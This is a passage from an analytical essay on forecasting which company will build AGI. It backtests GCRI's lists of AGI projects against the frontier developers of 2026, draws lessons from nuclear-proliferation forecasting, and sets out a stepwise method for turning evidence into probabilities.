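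Neither figure shows how much one person can matter to a frontier developer. An average effect of 5% could include hundreds of departures that change nothing and one that leads to the creation of Anthropic. The people who matter most may also have unremarkable records. An engineer who keeps 100,000 chips working during a training run might never publish a paper. Zeki also leaves out managers and executives, so Altman and Amodei wouldn't appear in its data.

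Career data may also become less useful as AI does more of the research. Some researchers told Axios they were changing jobs now because they expect their skills to lose value as AI systems take over the work. Weng went back to OpenAI to work on automating AI research. If the researchers who spoke to Axios are right, a company could lose many of its researchers without falling behind, as long as it keeps its models and chips.

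## Earlier lists and forecasts of who would build it

A forecaster can test a method by checking which candidates on an old list made progress. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), an American think tank, has published two lists of projects that aimed to build AGI. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, which Seth Baum wrote in 2017, covers 45 projects in 30 countries. GCRI's 2020 update covers 72 projects in 37 countries.

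GCRI meant the lists to ground debates about AGI policy in facts about real projects, not to serve as forecasts. It left later research to determine which projects were most capable, suggesting size as a rough stand-in for capability but warning that it might mislead. A backtest therefore judges the lists by a standard GCRI didn't claim they met. Still, they were probably the most thorough starting point in 2020 for anyone who wanted to know who might build AGI.

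### How GCRI found and described the projects

For the 2017 survey, Baum drew on 11 technical surveys, eight years of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* and seven years of AGI conference proceedings. He added two online lists, web searches and what he already knew. In 2020 GCRI also searched Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, where programmers share code, and took suggestions from readers. It searched mainly in English. A project counted as active if it had shown any activity in the previous three years, so the 2020 list included Uber AI Labs, which Uber had just closed.

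Better searching explains most of the growth from 45 projects to 72. When GCRI looked again at 2017 with its new methods, it found 70 projects active that year. It reports that by 2020, 13 of those had stopped and 15 new ones had appeared.

GCRI left out projects that worked only on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, unless they explicitly said that they were trying to build AGI. There were too many to examine individually, and they would have far outnumbered the other projects. This decision mattered more than all the searching, because every frontier developer of 2026 relies on deep learning. GCRI recognized the risk, writing that the field would look substantially different if AGI could come from such techniques.

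GCRI recorded each project's type of institution, country, size, stated goals, engagement with safety and any military connections, and whether the project published its code.

Of the 72 projects, 38 stated humanitarian goals and 26 stated intellectual ones, such as understanding the mind. (A project could have several goals.) Only three stated a profit goal, although 45 belonged to for-profit corporations. GCRI counted only explicit statements, and it defined "humanitarian" generously. Graphen, which sells AI to businesses, qualified by promising to "make an impact in real life!" Facebook's CommAI qualified for wanting to develop agents that would help people in their daily lives.

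Three projects belonged at least partly to a government, two at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and one at a French research institute. Nine projects had military connections, mostly funding for basic research. GCRI concluded that no government seemed to be pursuing AGI aggressively for strategic advantage, though it admitted that its methods would miss a secret programme. This conclusion has held up fairly well, since companies still train the leading models.

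GCRI put most of the projects, 53 in all, in its two smallest size classes (roughly 15 full-time people or fewer). Some were one person's hobby. Only four had about 50 people or more: DeepMind, OpenAI, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. Blue Brain was a Swiss attempt to simulate a mouse's brain, and the Human Brain Project was a European neuroscience consortium with the same founder, Henry Markram.

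### Which projects reached the frontier

To leave little room for argument, this backtest counts a project as a success if the organisation that ran it in 2020 was a frontier developer in November 2026. A project doesn't count as a success just because a frontier developer later bought it, as Google's parent company did with the robotics firm Vicarious in 2022.

The result depends on how many companies count as frontier developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were clearly ahead. A broader list of twelve adds Meta, xAI, Mistral and the six Chinese companies with notable models. The table shows where each company stood when GCRI made its 2020 list.

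| Frontier developer in late 2026 | Position in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Google | Listed, through DeepMind |
| OpenAI | Listed |
| Meta | Listed, through Facebook's CommAI |
| Tencent | Listed, through Tencent AI Lab |
| Alibaba | Existed, but GCRI checked it and left it out |
| Xiaomi, Z.ai | Existed, but not listed |
| Anthropic, Mistral, xAI | Not yet founded; some or all founders came from OpenAI or DeepMind |
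| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI | Not yet founded; founders came from elsewhere |

Four of the 72 listed projects (6%) belonged to organisations that reached the frontier, and those organisations make up 4 of the 12 frontier developers (33%). The list included two of the three leaders, which account for 2 of the 72 projects (3%).

These figures make the list look slightly more successful than it was. Meta's current models come from the laboratory it set up in 2025, and CommAI had little to do with them. Tencent was listed because it said that an agent that played a video game would help it towards AGI, but its AI laboratory didn't mention AGI among its research interests. Only DeepMind and OpenAI count if the same team has to reach the frontier. A more lenient scorer could add Baidu and Microsoft, which were on the list and still build their own models. That would make 6 of 72 projects and 6 of 14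 developers.

All four successes were already on the 2017 list, so that list has the better success rate, 4 in 45. None of the 39 projects that GCRI added in 2020 reached the frontier, and most of them were small private companies. One was AGi3, which by 2020 was selling a conversational assistant. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2008 essay had cited its predecessor, A2I2, for promising general intelligence within five years.

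### Overlooked companies and companies not yet founded

GCRI missed eight of the twelve, but only three of those existed at the time. Alibaba is the most instructive miss. GCRI searched carefully for AGI projects at Alibaba, Amazon, Apple, Intel, Salesforce, Sony and Twitter and found none, though it did find five Alibaba laboratories working on speech, vision, language and similar problems. Five years later Alibaba's chief executive told investors that AGI was the company's first aim in AI. GCRI had correctly reported what Alibaba was saying in 2020. But Alibaba already had the money, the data centres and a language laboratory, and it could change its stated aim much faster than a small company could acquire those resources.

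GCRI left out Google Brain for a similar reason, judging that it mostly did narrow AI. Google merged Google Brain into DeepMind in 2023, so the list correctly included Google but left out one of the two teams that now make up its AI laboratory.

Researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing founded Z.ai in 2019 as Zhipu AI. A search in English could easily miss a young Chinese company, and could also miss AI research at Xiaomi, which was best known for its phones. GCRI listed only one of the six Chinese companies in the table but three of the six Western ones. It found five projects led from China and took the many Chinese–American partnerships as a sign of cooperation. The 2017 survey had given more weight to possible growth, noting that some of China's small projects belonged to large organisations that could expand them quickly.

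The other five did not exist yet, so no search could have found them. But three of them (Anthropic, Mistral and xAI) had founders from OpenAI or DeepMind, both on the list. If these offshoots count, the list accounts for 7 of the 12 frontier developers and all three leaders.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because a forecaster in 2020 would have had to predict which offshoots would matter, and most have not reached the frontier. GCRI also misjudged the links between projects. It saw shared staff and joint research, including safety research by OpenAI and DeepMind, as evidence of a community working towards common goals, but the movement of staff has since produced several of the fiercest competitors.

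A forecaster looking six years ahead in 2020 should have assigned a lot of probability to companies that did not yet exist. Such companies took five of the twelve places, including one of the top three. That base rate is probably too high to apply from 2026 to 2032, because a new company could catch up with a few hundred million dollars in 2020 and would need far more now. Still, a forecast that divides all the probability among today's companies repeats the mistake of relying on the 2020 list.

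### What stated goals added to size and funding

A project's size was the best clue to whether it would become a leader. Two of the four largest did, and none of the other 68 did. If size had been irrelevant, the chance that both leaders would be among the four largest would have been 4/72 × 3/71, or about 0.2%.

The same calculation for the 38 projects with humanitarian goals gives 28%, so those goals may well have had nothing to do with success. For the 18 projects that GCRI rated as active on safety, it gives 6%. Engagement with safety may be a real clue, because people who expect to succeed at building AGI have more reason to worry about safety. But there are only two successes, and comparing them on seven attributes will probably turn up something they share by luck. Only the result for size is too strong to dismiss for that reason.

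A forecaster still couldn't have used size or funding to tell the two leaders from the two brain projects. The European Commission had committed about $1 billion over ten years to the Human Brain Project, and Microsoft invested the same amount in OpenAI in 2019, explicitly to develop AGI. Stated humanitarian goals wouldn't have helped either, since all four of the largest projects had them.

The four projects did differ in what they said they were making. OpenAI said it was trying to build AGI, and DeepMind wanted systems that could learn to solve any complex problem. Blue Brain wanted a simulated mouse brain, while the Human Brain Project wanted tools for neuroscience, medicine and computing. GCRI recorded whom a project hoped to benefit, but almost any project would say it hoped to benefit someone. A forecaster learns more from the product a project describes, because that affects whom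 it hires and what it buys.

The investor Kai-Fu Lee ignored companies' goals when he listed seven giants of the AI age in *AI Superpowers* (2018): Google, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. Four of the seven are among the twelve frontier developers of 2026, as many as GCRI named in a list about ten times as long. Lee included Alibaba, which GCRI had rejected for lack of a stated ambition, but he left out OpenAI, which was tiny beside the other companies and whose stated ambition was the main reason to take it seriously.

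Adding OpenAI to Lee's seven gives a list of eight that contains five of the twelve developers and two of the three leaders. This isn't very impressive, since it is easy to design a good list after the results are in, but the reasoning would have made sense in 2020. Rich technology companies belong on a list of candidates whatever they say about AGI, because they can change their minds. A smaller organisation belongs there if it both says it is building AGI and has the staff and money to make a serious attempt. A small project's announcement alone was almost no evidence that it would become one of the developers, as more than fifty entries in GCRI's survey show.

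### Forecasts of which company or country would be first

Some of the projects on GCRI's list forecast their own success. Kimera, a company in Oregon, announced in 2016 that its assistant Nigel was the first commercially deployable AGI. ORBAI, an American company founded in 2018, expected to reach true AGI by 2025. Both were wrong. Astrum, a Canadian company, set a ten-year target in 2019, though by the time of the survey its founder had taken a job elsewhere. The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a Japanese nonprofit, is aiming for about 2030. GCRI's entries for DeepMind and OpenAI include no target date. With so few cases, this difference could be chance, but small companies have more need of a bold date to get attention.

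Musk made one of the few early forecasts that gave a probability for a named company. In December 2018, in the same email in which he wrote that OpenAI needed billions a year, he put its chance of being relevant next to Google at 0% unless its execution and resources changed dramatically. OpenAI took a billion dollars from Microsoft seven months later, and much more after that. Its resources did change dramatically, so nobody can score the forecast. Musk may have been right that OpenAI would have faded without the money.

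Forecasts about countries have often been too vague to score. GCRI cites a 2009 article in which Goertzel compared the prospects of China and the West and concluded that AGI could come from either, depending on which factors proved important. It also cites a 2011 study by Baum and colleagues, who asked AGI experts about the merits of corporations, open-source communities and the American military as developers. The experts disagreed, and their answers were about who would make a good builder rather than who the builder will be.

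Lin Junyang forecast that a Chinese company had at most a 20% chance of overtaking the American leaders. This forecast is much easier to check because it has a probability and a deadline, though someone would still have to decide what counts as overtaking. No Chinese company had done it by November 2026, but that is weak evidence because the deadline falls between January 2029 and January 2031.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, puts a fictional American company called OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals. The company is fictional to avoid singling out a real one, so the scenario doesn't predict which company will be first. In late 2026 the leading American companies were usually within a few months of each other, at the close end of that range, and their order kept changing. The scenario also has China begin to nationalise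 its AI research in mid-2026 and gather its best researchers around a single company. Alibaba and Moonshot were still releasing competing models in November 2026, so that part looks wrong, or at least too early.

A scenario describes one path in detail. Its authors can think that path is the most likely one and still expect events to depart from it. Unless they give a probability for each part, readers can check which parts came true but can't tell how confident the authors were in them.

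In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that no start-up could handle superintelligence and that the American government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Such a project would contradict GCRI's picture, in which companies build AI and governments regulate them. His forecast could yet prove correct, though in 2026 the Trump administration was still encouraging companies to police themselves.

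Prediction markets produce probabilities, but they need a result that someone can check soon. Polymarket, a betting site, has run monthly markets on which company has the best AI model and has used Arena's rankings to settle them. These markets can be scored within weeks, but they forecast what Arena's users will prefer. Other rankings can differ, and in late November the Intelligence Index had a different leader from Arena. The best-known AGI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus are about when AGI will arrive, so they don't forecast which company will build it.

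A market for betting directly on which company will build AGI first would have a different problem, because bettors might wait many years for their money. At 4% interest, a dollar paid in 15 years is worth about 56 cents today. Unless the site pays interest on the stake, a $1 contract on a company should therefore trade at about 56 cents even if everyone knew that company would build AGI first in 2041. Anyone who read that price as a probability would think the company had little better than an even chance.

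## Forecasting who would build nuclear weapons

It may be years before anyone can score most forecasts of who will build AGI. But governments and scholars have been forecasting who would build or deploy nuclear weapons since the 1940s, and many of those forecasts can now be scored. Some of the worst mistakes came from assuming that foreign leaders would act prudently, and others from assuming that any country able to build a bomb would want one. A few political scientists have tried to make better forecasts by studying the leaders themselves first.

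### The missiles in Cuba

On 19 September 1962, American intelligence agencies jointly judged that the Soviet military build-up in Cuba was mainly meant to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attack, and that the Soviet Union was unlikely to base strategic missiles there. On 14 October a spy plane photographed the missile sites. The agencies were predicting where a country that already had nuclear weapons would put them, rather than who would build them, but both forecasts require predicting what a few people will decide about a dangerous technology.

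Sherman Kent headed the board responsible for the estimate. He explains in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964) that the analysts had no direct evidence that missiles were coming, so they reasoned from Soviet habits. Soviet leaders had been cautious in earlier crises and must have known how strongly Americans felt about Cuba. The analysts saw that missiles there would give the Soviet Union a considerable military advantage, but they thought taking the risk would be out of character.

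Kent defended them partly by pointing to how little they had to go on. Observers in Cuba had sent more than a thousand pieces of information over six months. The CIA's inspector general later found eight that could be related to strategic missiles. Kent thought that only two or three of these should have made anyone pause, and none of those had arrived by 19 September.

Some critics said that the analysts should have put themselves in the Soviet leaders' place. Kent found this advice insulting because it was so basic to the analysts' work. He recalled an intelligence service that had hired former Communists to play the Kremlin staff. The group learned to predict what an ideal Communist would do, and its solutions to Soviet problems were impeccably Marxist, but no actual Soviet leader would have considered them.

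Kent's analysts relied on a different ideal. He lists their usual assumptions about a foreign leader, including that he is sane, that he consults advisers and that he is well informed. They failed to foresee the missiles, he writes, because "we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". Kent took some comfort in the fact that Khrushchev had to back down, which he thought showed that the Americans had judged the danger better than Khrushchev had. But the analysts' job was to predict what Khrushchev would do, and being right about what he should have done didn't help them do that.

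Kent's most useful suggestion was to study how information reached Soviet leaders. He wondered whether Moscow had consulted Anatoly Dobrynin, its ambassador in Washington, who would surely have seen the risk. Moscow had kept the missiles secret from Dobrynin. An analyst who knew the Kremlin made decisions this way would have had reason to expect it to misjudge America in particular.

One wrong estimate doesn't prove the method was bad. If the chance of missiles was 10%, an analyst who called them unlikely would be right nine times out of ten. Kent says the same assumptions had produced correct estimates in hundreds of cases, though he gives no tally. He also describes many of the mental traps that analysts fall into, and Smith (2007) concludes from this in *The Perils of Analysis* that being aware of them is not enough.

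### India's tests in 1998

In March 1998 the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), a Hindu nationalist party, took power in India at the head of a minority coalition. Its manifesto had promised to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons". On 11 May India began a series of nuclear tests, which surprised American intelligence.

*U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best, 1998) describes several things that made the promise easy to discount. All the major Indian parties wanted to keep the nuclear option open, and the new prime minister, Atal Behari Vajpayee, had a reputation as a moderate. When American officials warned against testing, Indian leaders indicated they were reviewing their security policy and would do nothing hasty. Only a small circle knew of the plan, and the Indians took care to hide the preparations from satellites.

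David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, reviewed the failure for the director of central intelligence. He told reporters that officials had expected the BJP to behave as Americans would. For example, they assumed its manifesto was like a Western party platform, which politicians may drop once in office. This is the mirror-imaging that Heuer described. Jeremiah recommended consulting outside experts on the region and bringing in people to argue for contrary hypotheses.

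The analysts could also have cited India's record of restraint as a base rate. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, India had come close to a second test several times since its first in 1974 and had always pulled back, in 1995 because of American pressure. But that record should have counted for much less once the BJP won, because other governments had made those decisions. The BJP's predecessor had demanded an Indian bomb since 1964, when it had little prospect of power, so the party's promise was more than an election slogan.

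The political scientist Christine Fair argues that India's May 1998 nuclear tests should have been a tactical surprise at most, because Indian scientists had long wanted to resume testing and the BJP had often said it would let them. But Brookings' *Nuclear Weapons and Conflict in South Asia* reports that just before the tests, a BJP foreign policy official suggested that India might declare itself a nuclear power without testing. The BJP's manifesto was therefore good evidence that India would become an open nuclear power, but weaker evidence that it would test a weapon that May.

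### Leaders who want the bomb

The political scientist Jacques Hymans tried to identify in advance which leaders would want nuclear weapons. He argues in *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006) that most leaders don't want them, because the decision is so momentous and its consequences so uncertain. In 1965, the political scientist Stephen Cohen counted 34 dilemmas that Indian elites were discussing as they considered whether to build a bomb.

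Hymans thinks leaders decide whether to build nuclear weapons based on their idea of what their nation is. In the chapter *Leaders' national identity conceptions and nuclear choices*, he separates this idea into two parts. One is whether the leader thinks his nation and its main rival share some larger identity or are simply opposed. The other is whether he thinks his nation is naturally at least the rival's equal. Hymans calls a leader an "oppositional nationalist" if he sees the two nations as opposed and his own as at least equal. Such a leader feels both fear and pride, and wants the bomb without giving much thought to the drawbacks.

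Hymans tested this on leaders from France, Australia, Argentina and India. In the book's *Conclusion*, he reports that only five of the dozens he examined were clearly oppositional nationalists. Two of the five, Pierre Mendès France and Vajpayee, made the crucial decisions to give their countries nuclear arsenals. John Gorton of Australia tried to do the same, but his cabinet resisted. According to *Isotopes and Identity* (Hymans, 2000), Australia actively supported the spread of the bomb in the 1950s and 1960s, then helped lead the effort to stop it. Its geography hadn't changed, so geography can't fully explain the reversal.

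Argentina had a secret uranium enrichment plant, which looked like the start of a weapons programme. Conrado Varotto, the man behind it, told Hymans that Argentina could have built the bomb but didn't because "the bomb was not in our hearts". Varotto had an obvious reason to say so, but Hymans writes in *Understanding the Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* that further research convinced him it was true. The plant was meant to fuel submarines, and Argentina's military presidents never saw their rivalry with Brazil as a fight to the death.

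Hymans also quotes Vajpayee telling his men in 1998 that "there was no need for much thought". This fits the theory, but Vajpayee had had more than thirty years to think about the bomb, so he may have weighed the disadvantages earlier. The larger weakness is that Hymans already knew which countries had built the bomb when he developed the theory. It would be more convincing if somebody classified today's leaders and then checked which of them decided to build the bomb.

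### Former rebels

A leader's past is easier to observe than his idea of the nation. In *When Leaders Matter* (2013), a manuscript published as an article in 2015, Fuhrmann and Horowitz asked whether leaders who had taken part in a rebellion were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. They expected former rebels to prize national independence, distrust allies' promises of protection and accept more risk.

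Fuhrmann and Horowitz's data cover 1,322 leaders between 1945 and 2000, with one entry for each leader in each year. Former rebels account for about 36% of the entries, and leaders were pursuing the bomb in about 3%. In their full logit model, rebel experience has a coefficient of 2.089, which multiplies the odds of pursuing the bomb (the chance that a leader does divided by the chance that the leader doesn't) by e^2.089, or about 8. For a typical leader, this raises the chance of pursuing the bomb in a given year from about 4% to nearly 25%. For West Germany in 1974, replacing Helmut Schmidt with a former rebel would have raised the chance from 28% to 76%.

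The 25% applies only to a former rebel who has not yet spent a year in power without pursuing the bomb. The model's terms for time imply that after one such year, the chance falls to about 4% for a former rebel and 0.5% for anyone else. Former rebels who want the bomb tend to start pursuing it soon after they take power.

Countries that produce rebel leaders might also want the bomb for other reasons, so Fuhrmann and Horowitz controlled for recent civil war, coups and other irregular routes to power, democracy, wealth, trade, alliances, civilian nuclear agreements, membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the number of neighbouring countries. The effect of rebel experience remained. It also held when they compared leaders of the same country, and when they counted only the start of a programme. *Rebel With A Bomb* (2015), their summary of the published article, describes former rebels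 as five times more likely to pursue the bomb.

The evidence is thinner than the sample of 1,322 leaders suggests, because only 41 of them, in 16 countries, pursued nuclear weapons. Of those 41, 29 were former rebels, and 14 of the 29 came from France or Yugoslavia. Six of the Yugoslavs held office one after another between 1982 and 1987, so they can hardly be counted as six separate decisions. Fuhrmann and Horowitz found much the same result when they excluded the French leaders and when they used only one entry per leader, but the number of countries was still small. Most former rebels never pursued nuclear weapons. Even in the 1980s, leaders were pursuing them in only about 8% of the entries for former rebels, compared with 2% for other leaders.

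With so few cases, it is also easy to find some biographical detail shared by the leaders who wanted the bomb. Matsuura, Kubota and colleagues (2024), in *Who Pursues the Bomb?*, found that leaders who had studied in a Western nuclear power were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons, although study in the West in general made leaders less likely to. Their explanation is that students in nuclear powers see the benefits of having the bomb. It may be right, but somebody should test it on new cases before relying on it.

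The two leader-based approaches differ on who decided to build India's bomb. Hymans says Vajpayee made the crucial decision in 1998. Fuhrmann and Horowitz credit Lal Bahadur Shastri with starting the programme in 1964. Their main analysis drops a country once it has built the bomb, so it makes no prediction about Vajpayee.

### Threats, technology and forecasts that were too high

India's government gave a different explanation for its tests. At the United Nations' *Press Conference by Deputy Chairman of India's Planning Commission* (1998), Jaswant Singh cited five developments, including nuclear weapons in neighbouring countries and a changing balance of power in Asia. He was defending the tests to foreigners, and security was the most respectable reason he could give, but the threats were real. They explain why successive Indian governments kept the nuclear option open. They explain less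 well why Vajpayee ordered the tests within two months of taking office, because China had had the bomb since 1964.

*The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (Monteiro and Debs, 2014) explains whether countries build nuclear weapons by the threats they face, their strength relative to their enemies, and the protection they get from allies. Allied protection helps explain why Japan and West Germany, which were rich and had powerful enemies, never built a bomb. Consistent with this, the rebel study found that a defence pact with a nuclear superpower reduced the odds of pursuing the bomb by 78%. It also found that raising the number of civilian nuclear agreements from two to six more than doubled the chance of pursuing it. A forecaster can therefore use threats and technology to list candidates, then use what is known about their leaders to choose among them.

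Forecasters who looked mainly at technology expected far too many nuclear powers. As Hymans recounts, estimates from the 1960s predicted 15 to 25 by the end of the 1970s, when there were about seven. In the 1970s some forecasters expected as many as 35 by the end of the 1980s, when there were about nine. In the early 1990s many expected Germany and Japan to build nuclear weapons soon, and neither has. The number of countries that *could* build a bomb did grow roughly as people had feared. In *Theories of Nuclear Proliferation*, Hymans blames the overestimates on the widespread belief that states naturally want nuclear weapons and that only controls on supply can stop them.

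The forecasters can fairly argue that their warnings helped bring about the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which then kept their predictions from coming true. Hymans replies that few of the countries able to build the bomb had done so even before the treaty gained much influence in the mid-1970s, and that a determined government could easily have cheated. This is a good answer about the treaty, but American alliances, which were much older, may also have held countries back.

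### The scientists who carried on

Many of the physicists who started work on the American bomb feared that Germany would build one first. This was a reasonable forecast, since German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but it was wrong. By 1942, Germany had given up trying to build a bomb in time for the war. American investigators found strong evidence of this in November 1944, and Germany surrendered the following May. Scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, kept working and tested the first one on 16 July 1945.

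Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944, after he learned there was no German bomb to fear. He is the only scientist known to have left on grounds of conscience. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he recalled that the most common reason his colleagues stayed was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove correct. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some agreed with Rotblat but feared for their careers. He thought most scientists had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

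Rotblat was explaining other people's motives forty years later, and he had a stake in contrasting them with his own. But Richard Feynman, who stayed, gave an even less flattering account of himself. He said he had joined because of the German threat, and when Germany was defeated, it never occurred to him to reconsider.

Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, gave the best-known explanation at his 1954 security clearance hearing. He said that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after you have succeeded. Hinton echoed this when he explained why he worked on AI. In 1949, when the design for the hydrogen bomb was poor, Oppenheimer had advised against a crash programme to build it. He dropped his opposition after a much better design appeared in 1951. His accusers suspected him of disloyalty, so he had a reason to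 present his change of mind as a technical matter, but the dates fit his account.

These scientists had also joined by choice. Lise Meitner, who had helped to explain fission, refused to work on the bomb, and Isidor Rabi turned down a senior post at Los Alamos. A forecaster who asked only the staff there would have missed the people with the strongest objections. The staff also had little time to reconsider, because the first test came ten weeks after Germany's surrender, while the United States was still at war with Japan. Their behaviour is good evidence that people rarely abandon a project that is about to succeed, but weaker evidence about what people would do if they had years to think.

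### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

Several AI companies say they must build advanced AI because a worse rival would otherwise build it first. The Manhattan Project suggests that most of their researchers would keep working even if that rival dropped out. The Indian case suggests that a company's past restraint is a poor guide to its future behavior once somebody else is in charge. If a frontier developer replaced its chief executive, a forecaster should give more weight to what the new executive had been saying for years than to how often the company had paused development under the previous one.

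Leaders may matter even more in some AI companies than in governments. Gorton's cabinet could stop him, but Altman returned to OpenAI within days after its board dismissed him.

The nuclear comparison is much weaker for predicting how many builders there will be. Nuclear forecasters counted the countries that could build a bomb and didn't realise how few wanted to. GCRI's lists of AGI projects had the opposite problem, since every project on them was trying to build AGI but very few had the means. A forecaster who expected widespread restraint because of the nuclear record would probably be wrong about AI companies with enough money and chips.

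Money is a large part of the difference. A half-built bomb earns nothing, so a government has to want the finished weapon enough to pay for years of work. AI companies already earn billions from models that fall short of what they hope to build, so they can keep improving their models for ordinary commercial reasons. A company may reach AGI this way without anyone making the kind of momentous decision Hymans studied. That makes his theory hard to apply to a company, even one whose founder feels strong fear and pride.

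Private firms can also replace one another in a way that countries can't. When Argentina chose not to build a bomb, its physicists didn't move to Chile and build one there. If an AI company closed, its rivals would hire its engineers and take over its customers. A leader's restraint therefore makes their own organisation less likely to build the technology, but in AI it may have little effect on whether anyone builds it.

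Nuclear forecasts are also easier to score than AI forecasts. American aircraft picked up radioactive dust within days of the first Soviet test in 1949, which left no serious doubt that the Soviet Union had the bomb. No single event would settle whether someone had built AGI, as the argument over GPT-6 Astra showed. A few nuclear cases are unclear, since India called its 1974 explosion peaceful and Israel has never admitted to having the bomb, but most AI cases may be unclear in this way.

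## Turning the evidence into probabilities

Evidence about motives, careers and past conduct helps a forecaster only if it changes a probability that someone can check later. A workable procedure has seven steps.

1. Write down the outcome, the deadline and who will judge the result.
2. List the candidates, including a company that nobody has founded yet, a state project, and no success by the deadline.
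3. Screen them by the computing power, money and staff they could get in time.
4. Set starting probabilities from base rates.
5. Update on conduct, then private records, then career moves, then public statements.
6. Ask what the forecast would be for a stranger with the same history.
7. Publish the forecast and score it.

### The question, the candidates and the starting numbers

Nobody can score the forecast "OpenAI will build AGI", because it has no deadline and people disagree about what AGI is. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* lists such vagueness among the reasons old forecasts are hard to assess. Even a precise forecast can't be checked if the facts stay secret, as they might if a government built AGI. The forecaster can limit the question to systems that become public within, say, a year of the deadline, but this favours companies that announce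 their systems.

A study of nuclear forecasts is the closest thing to a test of the whole procedure. In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and generalists how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The last forecasts came due in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) report in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* that the specialists did better than the generalists, but that specialists on borders were no better than generalists at predicting border changes.

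The study also shows how much a base rate depends on the list of candidates. Tetlock asked about 21 plausible candidates in each of two years, and the answer was yes for five of the 42 questions with a 25-year horizon, or 12%. Only three countries became nuclear powers, but he had asked about two of them twice. If he had asked about 200 countries each time, including unlikely ones such as Iceland and Fiji, the same five would have given a base rate of about 1%. A forecaster who quotes a base rate for AGI projects therefore has to say which projects it counts.

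Screening shortens the list, but it should depend on what a candidate could acquire before the deadline. OpenAI would have failed a test of its existing resources in 2018, the year before Microsoft first invested $1 billion in it. It's also safer to give a weak candidate 1% than to delete it, because updating multiplies the starting probability, so a zero stays zero whatever the later evidence. Tetlock's forecasters had to answer in steps of 0.1, and 65% of their answers were zero.

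A forecast should include a starting probability for companies that don't exist yet. One of the three leading developers of late 2026 did not exist in 2020, which suggests a probability of up to a third for a six-year forecast, reduced somewhat because starting a company now costs more. The probability should be much lower for a two-year forecast, since even xAI took more than two years after incorporation to top a major index. For established companies, market odds can help if the forecaster first corrects them for interest.

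### Why conduct comes first

Conduct gets the most weight because people usually give up more by acting than by talking. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo describes the same reasoning about states. A country that cuts its own forces gives credible evidence of its intentions because it is then less able to fight. By that standard, an AI company that sold half its chips would reveal more about its intentions than one that postponed a training run, because the second company could still start the run whenever it liked.

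Private records come next because the people who wrote them had less reason to please the public. *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (Katagiri and Min, 2018) analysed more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin Crisis of 1958–63 to find out what changed the White House's view of Soviet resolve. Soviet actions had more influence than Soviet statements, and private statements had more than public ones. This supports the order of weights only indirectly, since it shows what persuaded American officials, who may have misjudged Soviet resolve.

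Career moves are also a kind of conduct, and an expensive one for someone who gives up shares by leaving. They rank third because people move for many reasons, the records mix up people with similar names, and a resignation may show only what one employee thinks. Katagiri and Min did not study career moves or anything similar, so this ranking is a judgment. The order is only a default, since the departure of a whole lead team can deserve far more weight than a stray email.

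Public statements come last, and psychologists have measured roughly how well stated intentions predict action. Prestwich et al. (2015) cite a review of studies of exercise, condom use and cancer screening. In the median study, 47% of the people who intended to act didn't, and only 7% of those who didn't intend to act did. If half of a group intends to exercise, learning that one member intends to exercise multiplies the odds that she will by about 2.6, while learning that she doesn't intend to divides them by about 5.7. A denial is therefore more informative than a declaration, although silence, such as Alibaba's about AGI in 2020, is not a denial.

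A stated intention to build AGI should count for less than a stated intention to exercise, because building AGI takes resources, such as 100,000 chips, that exercise does not. Sheeran and Webb (2016) report in *The Intention–Behavior Gap* that people carry out easy intentions more often than hard ones, and conclude that a stable intention is the best sign that someone will act. Legg was already working on AGI in 2000 and still was a decade later, which is much better evidence of intention than a company's first mention of AGI in its latest letter to investors.

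Psychologists have also compared intentions with past behaviour as predictors of what people do. Sheeran and Webb report a correlation of 0.53 between what people intended and what they later did across 422 studies. Yang, Li and Liu (2025), in *Inconsistency between words and deeds*, found a correlation of 0.41 in 92 studies of exercise. *Laying the Foundation for Pregnancy Physical Activity Profiling* cites a meta-analysis of health behaviours in which past behaviour was the strongest predictor of what people did next and explained a further 10.9% of the variation.

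Past behaviour is a good guide mainly to things people do often. In *Habit and Intention in Everyday Life*, Ouellette and Wood (1998) found that it directly predicts future behaviour when the behaviour is well practised and the setting stays the same. Otherwise people have to decide what to do, and their intentions matter more. Ji and Wood (2007) quote the psychologist Harry Triandis, who held that intention alone determines an act that is entirely new to the person.

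The weight given to each kind of evidence should depend on the question. If a company has released a model every few months, that record is the best evidence of whether it will release another in the spring. But most people never found a company, close one or hand one to a government, so there is little past conduct to go on when forecasting those decisions. Private conversations among the seven OpenAI staff who went on to found Anthropic might have revealed their plan, but OpenAI's record of model releases would not have.

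Forecasters also have to sort evidence by what happened, whatever its label. *Expressing intentions is not climate action* (Dablander, Lange and colleagues, 2025) criticises a study of nearly 8,000 people that was described as having motivated climate action, although it measured only what people said they intended to do. In AI, a company that announces a data centre has only made a statement, and the plan becomes conduct as the company pays for it.

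### An example with invented figures

Suppose the first company to build AGI by the end of 2032 could be A, B, C or N, where N stands for any company not yet founded. To keep the arithmetic short, the example assumes that one of them succeeds and leaves out state projects. B's lead research team then resigns to found a company.

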